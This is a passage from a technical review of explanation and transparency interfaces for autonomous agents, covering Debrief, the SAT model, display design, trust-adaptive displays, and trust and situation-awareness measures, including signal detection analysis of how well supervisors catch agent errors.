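Researchers also disagree about how much access Debrief has to the pilot's reasoning. Taylor and colleagues call the access direct, whereas Harbers and colleagues say Debrief determines what the pilot's beliefs must have been without access to the actual ones. Johnson's description falls somewhere between these, because Debrief records the pilot's beliefs but sometimes has to reconstruct them. It stores values from the pilot's working memory only after the pilot has selected a Soar operator, which may already have changed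 some of them. When that happens, Debrief has to look for an intermediate state in which the pilot would have made the same choice.

Johnson tried Debrief with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve and reports that the explanations were "extremely helpful" for checking the simulated pilot and building confidence in it. The reservists often questioned statements within an explanation, such as the claim that the simulated pilot had satisfied the rules of engagement, so Johnson added a way to ask why it held a belief. The program's clumsy English bothered them less, because they mainly wanted to understand how the simulated pilot thought. Johnson gives no figures and does not say whether the reservists found any faults, so it is hard to know whether their increased confidence was justified.

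The better design depends on what users need the explanation for. A method that runs the agent's rules is better for finding mistakes in them, because a reconstruction can repeat the developers' assumptions about those rules. In a training exercise, it may matter more that the explainer does not slow the agents down and can work with several agent architectures.

Harbers and colleagues propose building agents so that the same goals and beliefs both generate an action and explain it. Every goal and belief has to mean something to the user, but the agent's reasoning doesn't have to resemble a human's. This approach avoids much of the guesswork, but developers have to plan for it when they design the agent, so it would be difficult to add to a program like TacAir-Soar, which already had thousands of rules.

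### Where the reasons for a procedure come from

Even a perfectly faithful account of an agent's reasoning may not contain the reason a user wants. An example is Full Spectrum Command, an Army training game described in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), in which the player commands a company of about 120 simulated soldiers in a city. Its developers wanted the soldiers to explain themselves partly because players who lost might otherwise blame the software instead of their own orders.

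After a mission, the player can replay it, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon:

- what its mission is
- how far the mission has progressed
- how the platoon is divided into smaller units
- how many soldiers it has
- how much ammunition remains

The program answers questions by filling in sentence templates from a log that may contain tens of thousands of records. All five questions are factual. A player can learn that a platoon told to clear a building will secure the perimeter and then assault, but cannot ask why it secures the perimeter first, because the soldiers follow the procedure by rote and the program does not contain the reason for the sequence.

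Van Lent and colleagues discuss two remedies. Developers could write down the reason for each task, but this adds work whenever they create or change a task. Taylor and colleagues did something similar with their design knowledge. Alternatively, developers could give the agent the basic principles of the domain and have it plan its own procedures from them. The program could then answer a "why" question by retracing the planning, so the explanation would always match the behavior. Van Lent and colleagues prefer this option, though it requires a different kind of agent and does not help explain an existing one.

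An early version of the game also explained what squads and four-soldier fire teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep players focused on platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behavior that did not follow Army doctrine. Van Lent and colleagues note that players could not see these departures from doctrine by watching the soldiers. Removing the explanations therefore hid the errors without correcting them. The Army later evaluated the game as a training tool but did not mention the explanation feature in its results.

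Researchers at Pennsylvania State University tried to make explanations easier to build. *Designs for explaining intelligent agents* (Haynes, Cohen and Ritter, 2009) offers reusable designs for three kinds of explanation. Broadly, ontological explanations cover what the parts of an agent are, mechanistic explanations cover how those parts produce its behavior, and operational explanations cover how to use it. The designs draw partly on a study of what users ask when they work with an intelligent system. Haynes and colleagues demonstrated them in Herbal, a programming language for cognitive models. According to *A tutorial on herbal* (Ritter, Morgan and colleagues, 2005), the language's design was also based on research into users' questions. Developers still have to supply the reasons, but they can adapt an existing design instead of inventing an explanation system for each agent.

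### Did the answers help people find errors?

Before a simulated pilot goes into an exercise, testers usually watch it fly and compare what they see with a description of correct behavior. Taylor and colleagues tested whether the question-answering SAP made testers better at this.

Twelve people took part, six system testers and six knowledge engineers. The testers may have had some software engineering experience but had never built intelligent agents. The knowledge engineers had programmed agents for air combat but typically had no air combat experience themselves. Taylor and colleagues randomly assigned three people from each group to the question-answering panel and three to a reduced version, which imitated what testers would normally see in the military simulation.

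| Information | Reduced SAP | Question-answering SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude, speed and heading of both aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons, routes and replay controls | Yes | Yes |
| Range and bearing of the enemy | No | Yes |
| The pilot's goals and completed milestones | No | Yes |
| Situation and object summaries | No | Yes |

The participants first studied a detailed description of a correct intercept. They then watched three recordings in random order and answered questions about whether the pilot had behaved correctly. In one recording the pilot carried out the intercept properly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in another it began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed.

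Both groups did well overall. When the aircraft's flight clearly showed a decision, most participants judged it correctly with either panel. The groups differed when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason. Such errors were sometimes impossible to see from outside, and most users of the question-answering panel detected errors much more consistently. They also described the pilot's thinking better and were more accurate about specific times and distances.

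This is encouraging because errors of this kind are the main reason to display reasoning, but the study does not show how large the benefit was. Taylor and colleagues report no scores or statistical tests, and only six people used each panel. Suppose all six users of the question-answering panel had found a particular error and only two of the six users of the reduced panel had. If the panels were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large in one direction or the other about 6 percent of the time, and a smaller gap would be weaker evidence.

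It is also unclear which part of the panel helped. The question-answering version gave the enemy's range, which probably explains at least some of its users' greater accuracy about distances and may have helped them notice the premature intercept. It also listed the pilot's goals, so it isn't surprising that its users described those goals better. To find out what the answers themselves added, the researchers would have needed a third group with all of this information but no summaries, much like users of the original SAP.

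Taylor and colleagues also don't report what the summaries said about the two faulty pilots. A user might have spotted the wrong missile from an explanation, or elsewhere on the panel while ignoring the explanation. Only the first would be evidence that reconstructed reasons are useful when an agent doesn't behave as designed.

The participants had advantages that a supervisor in a live exercise would lack. They knew in advance from the description what correct behavior looked like, and they could rewind the recordings. They also had only one pilot to watch and a reason to expect mistakes. Using recordings ensured that everyone saw the same behavior, but it removed the pressure to decide before the missile was launched.

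No military pilots took part because none were available. Pilots might have used the panel differently, since they can judge an intercept from experience but are less likely to understand how the software works. The testers and the knowledge engineers performed about equally well, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the task and the participants' similar backgrounds. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the panel would suit people with very different expertise.

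The study measured whether people could find errors, which is only part of deciding when to rely on an agent. Each participant saw one correct intercept, and Taylor and colleagues do not report how often people mistook correct behavior for an error. A panel that made users suspicious of everything could help them find both faulty pilots and still lead them to overrule good ones. Participants never had to choose between letting a pilot continue and stepping in, and nobody asked how much they trusted it.

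## Which parts of the reasoning to show, and when

Taylor and colleagues designed the question-answering SAP around the questions users ask. Designers can instead start from what a supervisor needs to know when deciding whether to step in. Chen and colleagues did this in their 2014 model, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), which sorts the information on a display into three levels.

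### The three levels of the SAT model

The levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. For the content, Chen and colleagues drew partly on the belief-desire-intention framework, which describes an agent by what it believes about the world, what it wants to bring about and which plans it has committed to. They also used purpose, process and performance, which Lee and See list as the bases of trust in a system.

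Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it is taking or proposing. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are. For the pilot defending the airfield, a panel might show the following.

| SAT level | What the panel shows about the intercept |
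|---|---|
| 1. Current actions and plans | The pilot is intercepting a contact 12 kilometres away. It has selected a Sparrow missile and is turning to one side of the enemy. |
| 2. Reasoning | Electronic identification and the E-2C both indicate that the contact is hostile, and the rules of engagement permit an attack. The Sparrow's range is 5 kilometres, so the pilot cannot fire yet. The turn will give it a better shot than a head-on approach. |
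| 3. Projected outcomes | The pilot should be in firing position in about 20 seconds. The enemy will reach the airfield in three minutes if nobody stops it. The missile will probably hit, but the enemy may turn away first. |

The original SAP covered most of level 1, and the question-answering version added much of level 2. Neither offered much at level 3, although a user could estimate from the launch acceptability region how soon the pilot would be able to fire. Level 3 is awkward for a rule-based pilot, which may select a turn by applying a rule for the current conditions, without predicting what the turn will achieve. Developers could compute a prediction separately, but users might wrongly assume the pilot had acted on it.

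The SAT levels describe what an interface offers, whereas Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, each building on the one before. Chen and colleagues say that a user may not need all three SAT levels. A user with only seconds to decide might look at the proposed action and its expected outcome and skip the reasoning. The user could then judge whether the outcome is desirable, but would have to trust the prediction.

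Chen and colleagues place uncertainty at level 3 because predictions are rarely certain. A pilot can also be unsure about the present, such as whether the contact is hostile. Uncertainty about the contact's identity matters more than uncertainty about its arrival time, so a panel should attach uncertainty to the fact it concerns rather than give an overall confidence score, which would hide which fact is uncertain.

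Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make AI systems understandable to their users, have built a similar framework on Endsley's levels. It also covers systems without plans or goals, such as a program that labels images. Its first two levels explain what a system did and why, much as in the SAT model. Its third level is broader and includes what the system would do in other circumstances and what would have to change for it to produce a different result. For example, a user could learn that the pilot will return to its patrol if the enemy turns away, or that it would already have fired if it had selected a longer-range missile.

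Answers like these help users anticipate behavior they have not yet seen, but they are harder to produce. A program has to work out what the agent would decide under changed conditions, as Debrief did by removing items from the pilot's memory. Someone also has to choose which changes to consider. The framework's developers suggest starting from the alternative the user probably had in mind when asking why.

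### When the agent also needs to understand the user

In the original SAT model, information flows from the agent to the user. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) revised the model for agents that act more like teammates and can learn from people or at least understand what they say. The revised model has what they call bidirectional transparency: the user and agent both share their goals, reasoning and projections, and both keep track of who is responsible for which part of the task.

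Suppose the pilot breaks off a chase to save fuel for the rest of its patrol. The user knows that a tanker aircraft is coming, but the pilot does not. If the panel shows only that the pilot has turned back, the user may see that something is wrong without knowing what to correct. If the panel also gives fuel as the reason, the user can tell the pilot to disregard that limit. This works only if the pilot can accept the correction and plan again.

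The revision also describes how the three levels affect one another over time. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. Its choice of the tree determines which obstacles matter and what it can expect to reach. It meets an obstruction, learns from it and plans a different route to the sign. It then gets stuck in a mud puddle, detects that its situation no longer matches its prediction and adopts a new goal of getting out. A panel for this vehicle would have to update all three levels together, because showing the new goal beside the old arrival time would mislead the user about the plan.

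An agent can also misunderstand the people it works with. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a simulated robot that accompanies infantry and sometimes mistakes soldiers crawling under an obstacle for soldiers taking cover from enemy fire. If a display showed what the robot believes its squad is doing, the soldiers could notice the mistake.

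Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that two-way communication could also protect users from too much information, because users could specify what they need, but the researchers had not tested this. Communication takes time in both directions, and a user who can easily tell one pilot about the tanker may struggle to keep five pilots informed.

### Text, icons and maps

The SAT model identifies what to show but not how to show it. Cha and colleagues wrote their report for the US Army Research Laboratory to fill this gap. It includes thirteen principles of display design by the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his co-authors, several of which apply directly to a panel for the pilot:

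- Information that users have to combine should be close together or visibly linked. The distance to the enemy belongs beside the range of the missile.
- Users should not have to remember what the screen could show them, such as the pilot's previous goal.
- Symbols with different meanings should be easy to tell apart, and a colour should mean the same thing on every display.
- A display that predicts what will happen is usually better than one that leaves users to work it out.

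Two versions of a planning display for unmanned vehicles illustrate the first principle. Researchers built them for IMPACT, a US Defense Department project in which an agent recommends one plan and offers another as an alternative. The first version used pie charts to show how much weight the agent gave to factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The charts for the two plans were one above the other, so users had to compare them slice by slice. The second version marked both plans on the same vertical scales for time, coverage, fuel and capability. A higher marker meant a better result, and the scales ran from most important on the left to least important on the right. Users could see at a glance where the plans differed and how highly the agent ranked those factors.

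Maps work well for showing information about place. In one interface that Chen and colleagues describe, a dashed line marks a route the agent proposes, and the line becomes solid once the user confirms it. A map can also show predicted limits. Cha and colleagues reproduce a display for a swarm of drones. Dark shading marks the ground a drone has covered, light shading marks the ground it will cover, and areas it lacks the battery to cover are unshaded. A yellow line marks the stretch where the drone could reach its next waypoint but not get home, and a red line marks the stretch where it could not reach the waypoint.

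A map is less useful for showing abstract reasons, such as why the agent chose one vehicle over another. Chen and colleagues report a suggestion to show these reasons through the vehicles' icons. A larger icon would mean that the vehicle could reach the target sooner, and a fainter one that its equipment was less suitable. A user could then see why the agent passed over the closest vehicle. In the second IMPACT display, however, a faint icon meant that the agent was uncertain about the vehicle. Someone who moved from one display to the other could mistake an unsuitable vehicle for one that the agent knew little about.

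Text can state a reason exactly but takes longer to read than icons. The infantry robot, part of the Autonomous Squad Member project, therefore has a small panel of icons that soldiers can read at a glance. The icons show what the robot is doing, its strongest motive and the resources it expects to use. Cha and colleagues point out that the panel hides how the robot weighed its other motives. A soldier might see that it is saving time without learning that it almost chose to save its battery. They suggest making the fuller reasoning available on request.

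The displays in this project also show that the SAT levels only loosely define what goes on a screen. In the first experiment, the researchers counted icons for hazards such as enemy fire and rough ground as level 2 information, because hazards influence the robot's reasoning. In the second, they included the robot's perception of its surroundings in level 1. Two studies that report the effect of adding level 2 may therefore have added different kinds of information.

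### Showing uncertainty

People often misread probabilities, especially extreme ones, so expressing uncertainty as a number such as "95 percent likely to hit" can mislead them. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small even though the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. If these are the chances that a contact is hostile, the higher figure means one mistaken attack in 100 instead of one in 20.

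Pictures can convey uncertainty better than numbers. In a 2002 study that Cha and colleagues describe, people had to decide whether an icon represented something hostile, shown as a skull and crossbones, or friendly, shown as a dove. The icon looked more degraded the less certain the classification was. People did better with the degraded icons alone than with numerical probabilities added. In another study, people identified air traffic in fewer attempts when a display marked uncertain positions with circles and uncertain sensor values with thicker lines.

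Explaining the source of uncertainty can also help. The second IMPACT display used hollow markers for uncertain predictions and explained them in yellow text at the same height on the screen. For example, a user who read that the agent did not know the condition of a road, and who had just received a report on that road, could resolve the uncertainty. A label such as "70 percent confident" would not tell the user what to check.

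The wording of a prediction also influences decisions. People tend to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses and fewer when it is described in terms of gains, even if the odds are the same. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. Either wording may push users toward a particular choice, even when the numbers are accurate.

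### A recent interface for autonomous satellites

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has applied the SAT levels to an agent very different from a Soar pilot. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype interface for supervising satellites that inspect other spacecraft. A neural network trained by trial and error in simulation generates a satellite's movement commands. A separate safety filter checks each command against limits such as a minimum distance from other spacecraft. If a command would break a limit, the filter changes it before it reaches the thrusters.

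The interface is meant to show what this combined system commanded, why, and what it is likely to do next. Before a mission, the user sees several predicted flight paths, each from a network trained with different priorities, such as saving fuel or time. The user can choose one or substitute a manual plan, and can reorder the safety limits, change their values or switch them off. During the mission, a timeline would show when the filter intervened and which limit it was enforcing.

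The timeline gives an exact reason for each correction, because the filter works from explicit rules, but it does not explain why the network issued the unsafe command. The user knows the network's general priorities but sees no chain of goals like the pilot's. Frequent corrections on the timeline could still be a sign to the user that the network is relying on the filter. Hobbs and colleagues report that networks trained with a safety filter can come to depend on it unless the training penalizes them for each correction.

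The published screens are mock-ups, and Hobbs and colleagues left tests with users for later work.

### What extra information costs

All these displays make the user read more. Suppose a pilot will fire in 20 seconds and its reasons for the attack take eight seconds to read. A user watching one pilot can finish in time, but a user watching five would need 40 seconds to read all their reasons and would have to let some attacks go ahead unchecked.

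Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that users in the second IMPACT experiment made better decisions with more information but took longer. More information does not always improve decisions. In an experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that recommends routes for a convoy, users did better when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The benefit disappeared when it also said how old the information was, perhaps because users did not know what to make of an hour-old report of fog. Yet users who were told the age of the information reported more trust in the agent than those given only the reason, so a designer choosing between the two displays by reported trust would have picked the less helpful one.

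One compromise is to keep the action and its predicted outcome on screen and show the reasoning only when the user asks. This saves time, but it only works if the user suspects a problem. If a pilot attacks a target without identifying it, and the target happens to be a real enemy, the user has little reason to ask.

### Calculating the smallest sufficient display

Some engineers have tried to determine the right amount of information mathematically. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (2020), Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues look for the smallest set of displayed quantities from which a user can work out what a task requires. Their example is a robot that carries a camera and moves along a line, and the user's task is to keep it above a minimum speed.

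Four numbers describe the robot: position, velocity, acceleration and the direction in which the camera points. Together they form its state, x. The robot changes according to

`dx/dt = Ax + Bu`

where dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes and u stands for the control commands. The matrix A describes how the present state affects the change, and the matrix B describes how the commands affect it. The display shows

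`y = Cx`

where y is the list of displayed values and the matrix C picks them out of the state. Choosing a display means choosing C. The method does this in five steps.

1. List what the user could infer from each quantity. Vinod and colleagues assume that a user who watches a value can also tell how fast it is changing, how fast that rate is changing, and so on until the commands directly affect the result. Position therefore reveals velocity and acceleration. Acceleration does not reveal velocity, because the user would have to know the starting speed.
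2. For each possible set of displayed quantities, S, count the independent parts of the state that the user can work out. This count is the user information index, Γ(S). Mathematically, each quantity s is a row of numbers that picks one value out of the state, and multiplying the row by A gives its rate of change. Γ(S) is the number of independent rows among s, sA, sA² and so on for every s in S, stopping where the commands enter.
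3. Check whether the set is enough for the task. If S_task contains the quantities that define the task, here only velocity, the condition is `Γ(S) = Γ(S ∪ S_task)`, where ∪ means that the two sets are combined. In other words, adding the task's quantities to the display would tell the user nothing new.
4. Check whether the set suits the user's trust. The condition is `Γ(S) ≥ k`, where k runs from 1 for a user with full trust to the highest possible index, here 4, for a user with none.
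5. Among the sets that pass both checks, choose the one with the fewest quantities.

| Displayed | What the user can work out | Γ(S) | Enough for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, velocity, acceleration | 3 | Yes |
| Velocity | Velocity, acceleration | 2 | Yes |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 1 | No |
| Camera direction | Camera direction | 1 | No |
| Position and camera direction | All four | 4 | Yes |

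The smallest sufficient display shows either position or velocity when k is 1 or 2, position when k is 3, and both position and camera direction when k is 4.

The example also reveals a weakness in the method, which ignores how much effort users need to infer something. At high trust, it rates position and velocity as equally good, although a person checking a minimum speed would much rather have a speedometer than estimate the speed mentally from a changing position. Vinod and colleagues assume that designers will present the information in a form people can use, but their formula counts whatever users could infer in principle.

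Vinod and colleagues also applied the method to a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators, where the user has to keep power flowing to one location. In normal operation, a user with high trust needed readings from all the generators involved in the task, and a user with no trust needed readings from all 54. With every other generator out of action, the method found a high-trust display that left out two of the task's generators, because the user could in theory infer their state from the others. The search took about 27 hours on a laptop processor, so designers would have to prepare such displays before an emergency. The researchers report no test with users.

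The method suits the physical quantities on a panel, such as range and speed. It cannot represent the pilot's reasons, because they are not part of a physical state that changes according to A and B.

Vinod and colleagues focus on users who trust the agent too little. They assume that more information will help these users and that trusting users need less. A user who trusts a faulty agent too much would therefore get the smallest display, which would make the fault harder to notice. They say it may be possible to extend their approach to overtrust.

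### Adjusting the display to the user's trust and workload

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) estimate the user's trust and workload during the task and change the display accordingly. In their simulated mission, a participant searches 15 buildings, about half of which contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot surveys the building and recommends light or heavy armour. The robot is right 70 percent of the time. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but a participant who meets gunmen in light armour loses another 20 seconds.

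The robot can present its recommendation in three ways. The low-information display gives only the finding and the recommended armour. The medium display adds a bar with the sensor reading, and the high display also adds seven thermal images from inside the building. The images let participants look for gunmen themselves, so they are evidence about the building more than an explanation of the robot's reasoning.

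That evidence is valuable because the robot's advice is often poor. When it recommends light armour, there is a 30 percent chance that gunmen are present. Following the advice then takes 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. Without other information, a participant would do best to wear heavy armour every time. Participants did not know how often the robot was wrong.

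Trust and workload are hidden, so the program has to estimate them from behavior. Akash and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions when the true state is uncertain. It has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The participant's present state: low or high trust, with low or high workload |
| s′ | The participant's next state |
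| a | The recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and how much information the display gives |
| o | What the program observes: whether the participant accepts the recommendation, and how quickly |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | The probability of moving from state s to s′ after a |
| E(o \| s′) | The likelihood of seeing behavior o in state s′ |
| b(s) | The program's present estimate of the probability of state s |
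| b′(s′) | Its new estimate, after seeing o |

After each decision, the program updates its estimate:

`b′(s′) = E(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N`

Σ means adding up the results for all four present states, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The program first predicts how the participant's state may have changed, then corrects the prediction based on what the participant did.

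To choose a display, the program needs a measure of success. Akash and colleagues use

`R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W`

R_T is the expected search time, including any injury, and R_W is the expected time to decide. Both count as negative numbers, so less time means a higher reward, R. The weight ζ balances the two, and a higher ζ gives more importance to choosing the right armour.

The program then selects the amount of information, a, that maximizes `Σ b(s) Q(s, a)`. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from that point on if the participant is in state s and the program shows amount a. Each later building counts 0.9375 times as much as the one before. To simplify the calculation, the program computes Q as if the participant's state will be fully observable from the next building on.

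Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities from an online experiment in which 221 people each completed one mission with each of the three displays. They excluded 25 people who took unusually long to make a decision, leaving 196. The high-information display was usually the most likely to turn high trust into low trust, because participants could see when the robot was wrong. It was also the most likely to keep a participant's workload high. When workload was high, the medium-information display was more likely than the low-information one to reduce it, perhaps because too little information left people unsure what to do.

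With equal weight on both goals (ζ = 0.50), the program never chose the high-information display, because it slowed people down too much. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it used that display when the participant very probably had high trust, to prevent blind acceptance. Vinod and colleagues' rule would instead give a trusting user less information.

The program can also choose displays to raise trust. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the equal-weight version picks displays that make the participant more likely to accept. This saves time, because accepting takes 7 seconds and refusing takes 17 on average. But the robot's heavy-armour and light-armour recommendations are each wrong 30 percent of the time. If participants extend the extra trust to the next light-armour recommendation, they will be more likely to walk into gunfire.

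Akash and colleagues tested the adaptive displays on new participants, keeping data from 100 of 120 in one study and 97 of 104 in another. The display clearly affected search time and decision time. The fixed high-information display led to the best armour choices but the slowest decisions. The adaptive displays fell between the fixed low and high displays on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, participants made better armour choices than with the fixed medium display but took longer to decide.

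The results show that designers can use ζ to trade speed against accuracy, but not that this depends on tracking trust. A program that switched between displays at random might also produce results between the two extremes. Ruling this out would have required a group that saw the same mixture of displays in an order unrelated to their behavior.

It is also doubtful whether the program was tracking trust at all. In the fitted model, people with high trust accept a recommendation about 98 percent of the time, and people with low trust reject it more than 99 percent of the time. If the program puts the chance of high trust at 60 percent and the participant then rejects a recommendation, the estimate falls to about 3 percent. But the participant may have rejected it because they saw a gunman in a thermal image, and may still trust the robot when the images are unclear. The program would still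 choose the next display as if the participant had lost that trust.

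## How researchers measure whether trust matches reliability

Akash and colleagues estimated participants' trust mainly from whether they accepted the robot's recommendations. Other researchers ask users how much they trust an agent. Neither measure alone shows whether trust matches the agent's reliability. If a new panel raises users' average trust in the simulated pilot from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, that is an improvement only if they trusted the pilot too little before.

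Researchers sometimes treat higher trust as the goal. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested three displays for the infantry robot. They cited Lee and See's advice that appropriate trust matters more than high trust, but they hypothesized that more transparency would raise trust. Trust rose in only one of the three groups, and that group understood the situation no better than the others, so trust scores alone would have made its display look like the best.

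### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which became a journal article in 2000. Users rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and the other seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable".

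To develop the scale, the researchers had 120 people rate how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, so the researchers treated the two as opposite ends of a single dimension. Thirty people then compared 30 of the words in pairs. The researchers grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group.

These participants rated words rather than a system they had just used. Jian and colleagues called for experiments that would make a system worse and check whether trust ratings and use of the system both fell. A review in George Mason University's database of rating scales (2025) criticizes the researchers because they did not report how they turned the words into statements and may never have tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that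 the scale is skewed toward positive ratings. This is a particular problem for anyone who takes an average of 5 out of 7 to mean that users trust an agent. It matters less when comparing two groups that fill in the same questionnaire.

A single trust rating cannot show calibration, even if the questionnaire is perfect, because a rating of 6 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular success rate. Researchers can instead vary the agent's reliability and check whether the ratings change with it. For example, if radar jamming makes the pilot less accurate, users' trust should fall when the jamming starts. Researchers can also ask users how many of the pilot's next 100 decisions will be right, then compare their answers with the actual number.

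### Questions about the situation

A second kind of measure tests what users know. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the displays and ask the user about the situation. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be clear and relevant, with answers that are easy to mark right or wrong.

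For a panel, researchers need questions about both the world and the agent. The following might suit the pilot defending the airfield.

| Level of awareness | About the world | About the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How far away is the contact? | Which contact is the pilot pursuing? |
| Comprehension | Is the contact hostile? | Why has the pilot not fired yet? |
| Projection | When will the contact reach the airfield? | What will the pilot do if the contact turns away? |

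Researchers should score the two columns separately, because a user can understand the pilot well and still share its mistakes about the world.

Freezing a simulation interrupts the user's work, and nobody can freeze a real mission. The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the user answers questions one at a time while the task continues. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, explains that SPAM also records how long the user takes to answer and lets a busy user put off a question. Response times are useful for studying panels because a user who can find the distance to the enemy on the screen in a second doesn't have to remember it.

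Both methods can favour the more detailed display. Users who can't see the pilot's reasons can only guess why it has not fired, so those who can will probably score higher on that question even if the information is no use to them. Boyce and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing all three groups on questions that everyone could answer from their display. Even then, good answers do not guarantee good decisions, because a busy user may notice a mistake and still not correct it.

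### What users do with the agent's decisions

Researchers can also record whether users accept, check or override each decision. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies have linked how often users follow an AI's predictions to both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although these are different ideas. Researchers can't infer either from a high acceptance rate unless they also know how often the agent was right.

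An acceptance rate can also hide differences between kinds of decision. If the pilot labels every contact hostile or harmless, a user might check each "hostile" label carefully but never question a "harmless" one. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats responses to alarms and all-clears as somewhat independent because different factors affect them. Researchers should therefore count responses to each label separately.

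Users may also accept a decision because they would have made the same one themselves. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only cases in which a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. In some of the datasets they analysed, people had given their own answer before seeing the advice. In others, the researchers estimated the disagreements from a separate group that received no advice. The second approach is more practical for a panel, because a supervisor can't decide on every turn before the pilot makes it.

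### Separating discrimination from suspicion

A useful panel should help users accept the agent's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Researchers can measure this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study how well people catch an AI's errors.

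The calculation starts with two shares. H is the share of correct recommendations that users accept, and F is the share of wrong ones that they accept. From these, researchers calculate

`d' = z(H) − z(F)`

`c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2`

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. By symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

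Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation gives the user an impression of how sound it is, and that the user accepts any that seem sound enough. Correct recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some correct ones. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong recommendations make. It is 0 if users accept both equally often. Bias, c, is negative if users lean toward accepting recommendations and positive if they lean toward rejecting them. Some researchers count rejecting a wrong recommendation, rather than accepting a correct one, as a "hit", which leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

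Suppose three groups of users each receive 500 recommendations from the pilot, of which 400 are correct and 100 are wrong. Display A shows only the recommendation. Displays B and C add the pilot's reasoning in two different designs.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 380 of 400 | 360 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
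| H | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Right decisions | 82% | 86% | 73% |
| d' | 1.12 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| c | −1.08 | −0.38 | −0.12 |

For Display A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.70) is 0.524, so d' is 1.645 − 0.524, or about 1.12. Users decided correctly when they accepted a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one, so the percentage of right decisions is (380 + 30) ÷ 500, or 82%.

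Misuse, or accepting wrong recommendations, falls by more than half with both B and C, so a study that reported only misuse would make the two displays look almost equally good. But only B helps users tell good recommendations from bad. Users of C have practically the same d' as users of A and are just more suspicious. They reject 100 correct recommendations, compared with 20 for users of A, and are right less often than the 80 percent they would achieve by accepting everything.

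C is still better than A if a case of misuse does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a case of disuse, because moving from A to C prevents 37 cases of misuse and causes 80 of disuse. That might be true when the pilot is about to fire at an airliner. But designers might achieve the same effect by telling users to be more careful. B is better than C however harmful each kind of mistake is, because it leads to fewer of both.

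The measures can also show that people are too reluctant to take advice. Across the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they tended to stick with their own answer.

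### What a fair test needs

Discrimination is hard to measure when each user sees only a few wrong recommendations. If a user sees five and rejects them all, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which describes tests of how well people work with AI, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. F then becomes 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.08. If the user had accepted one of the five, the corrected F would be 0.25 and d' would be about 0.7 lower. A single decision would therefore change d' by as much as the difference between Displays A and B. Researchers need more wrong recommendations per person, or enough participants to average out this variation.

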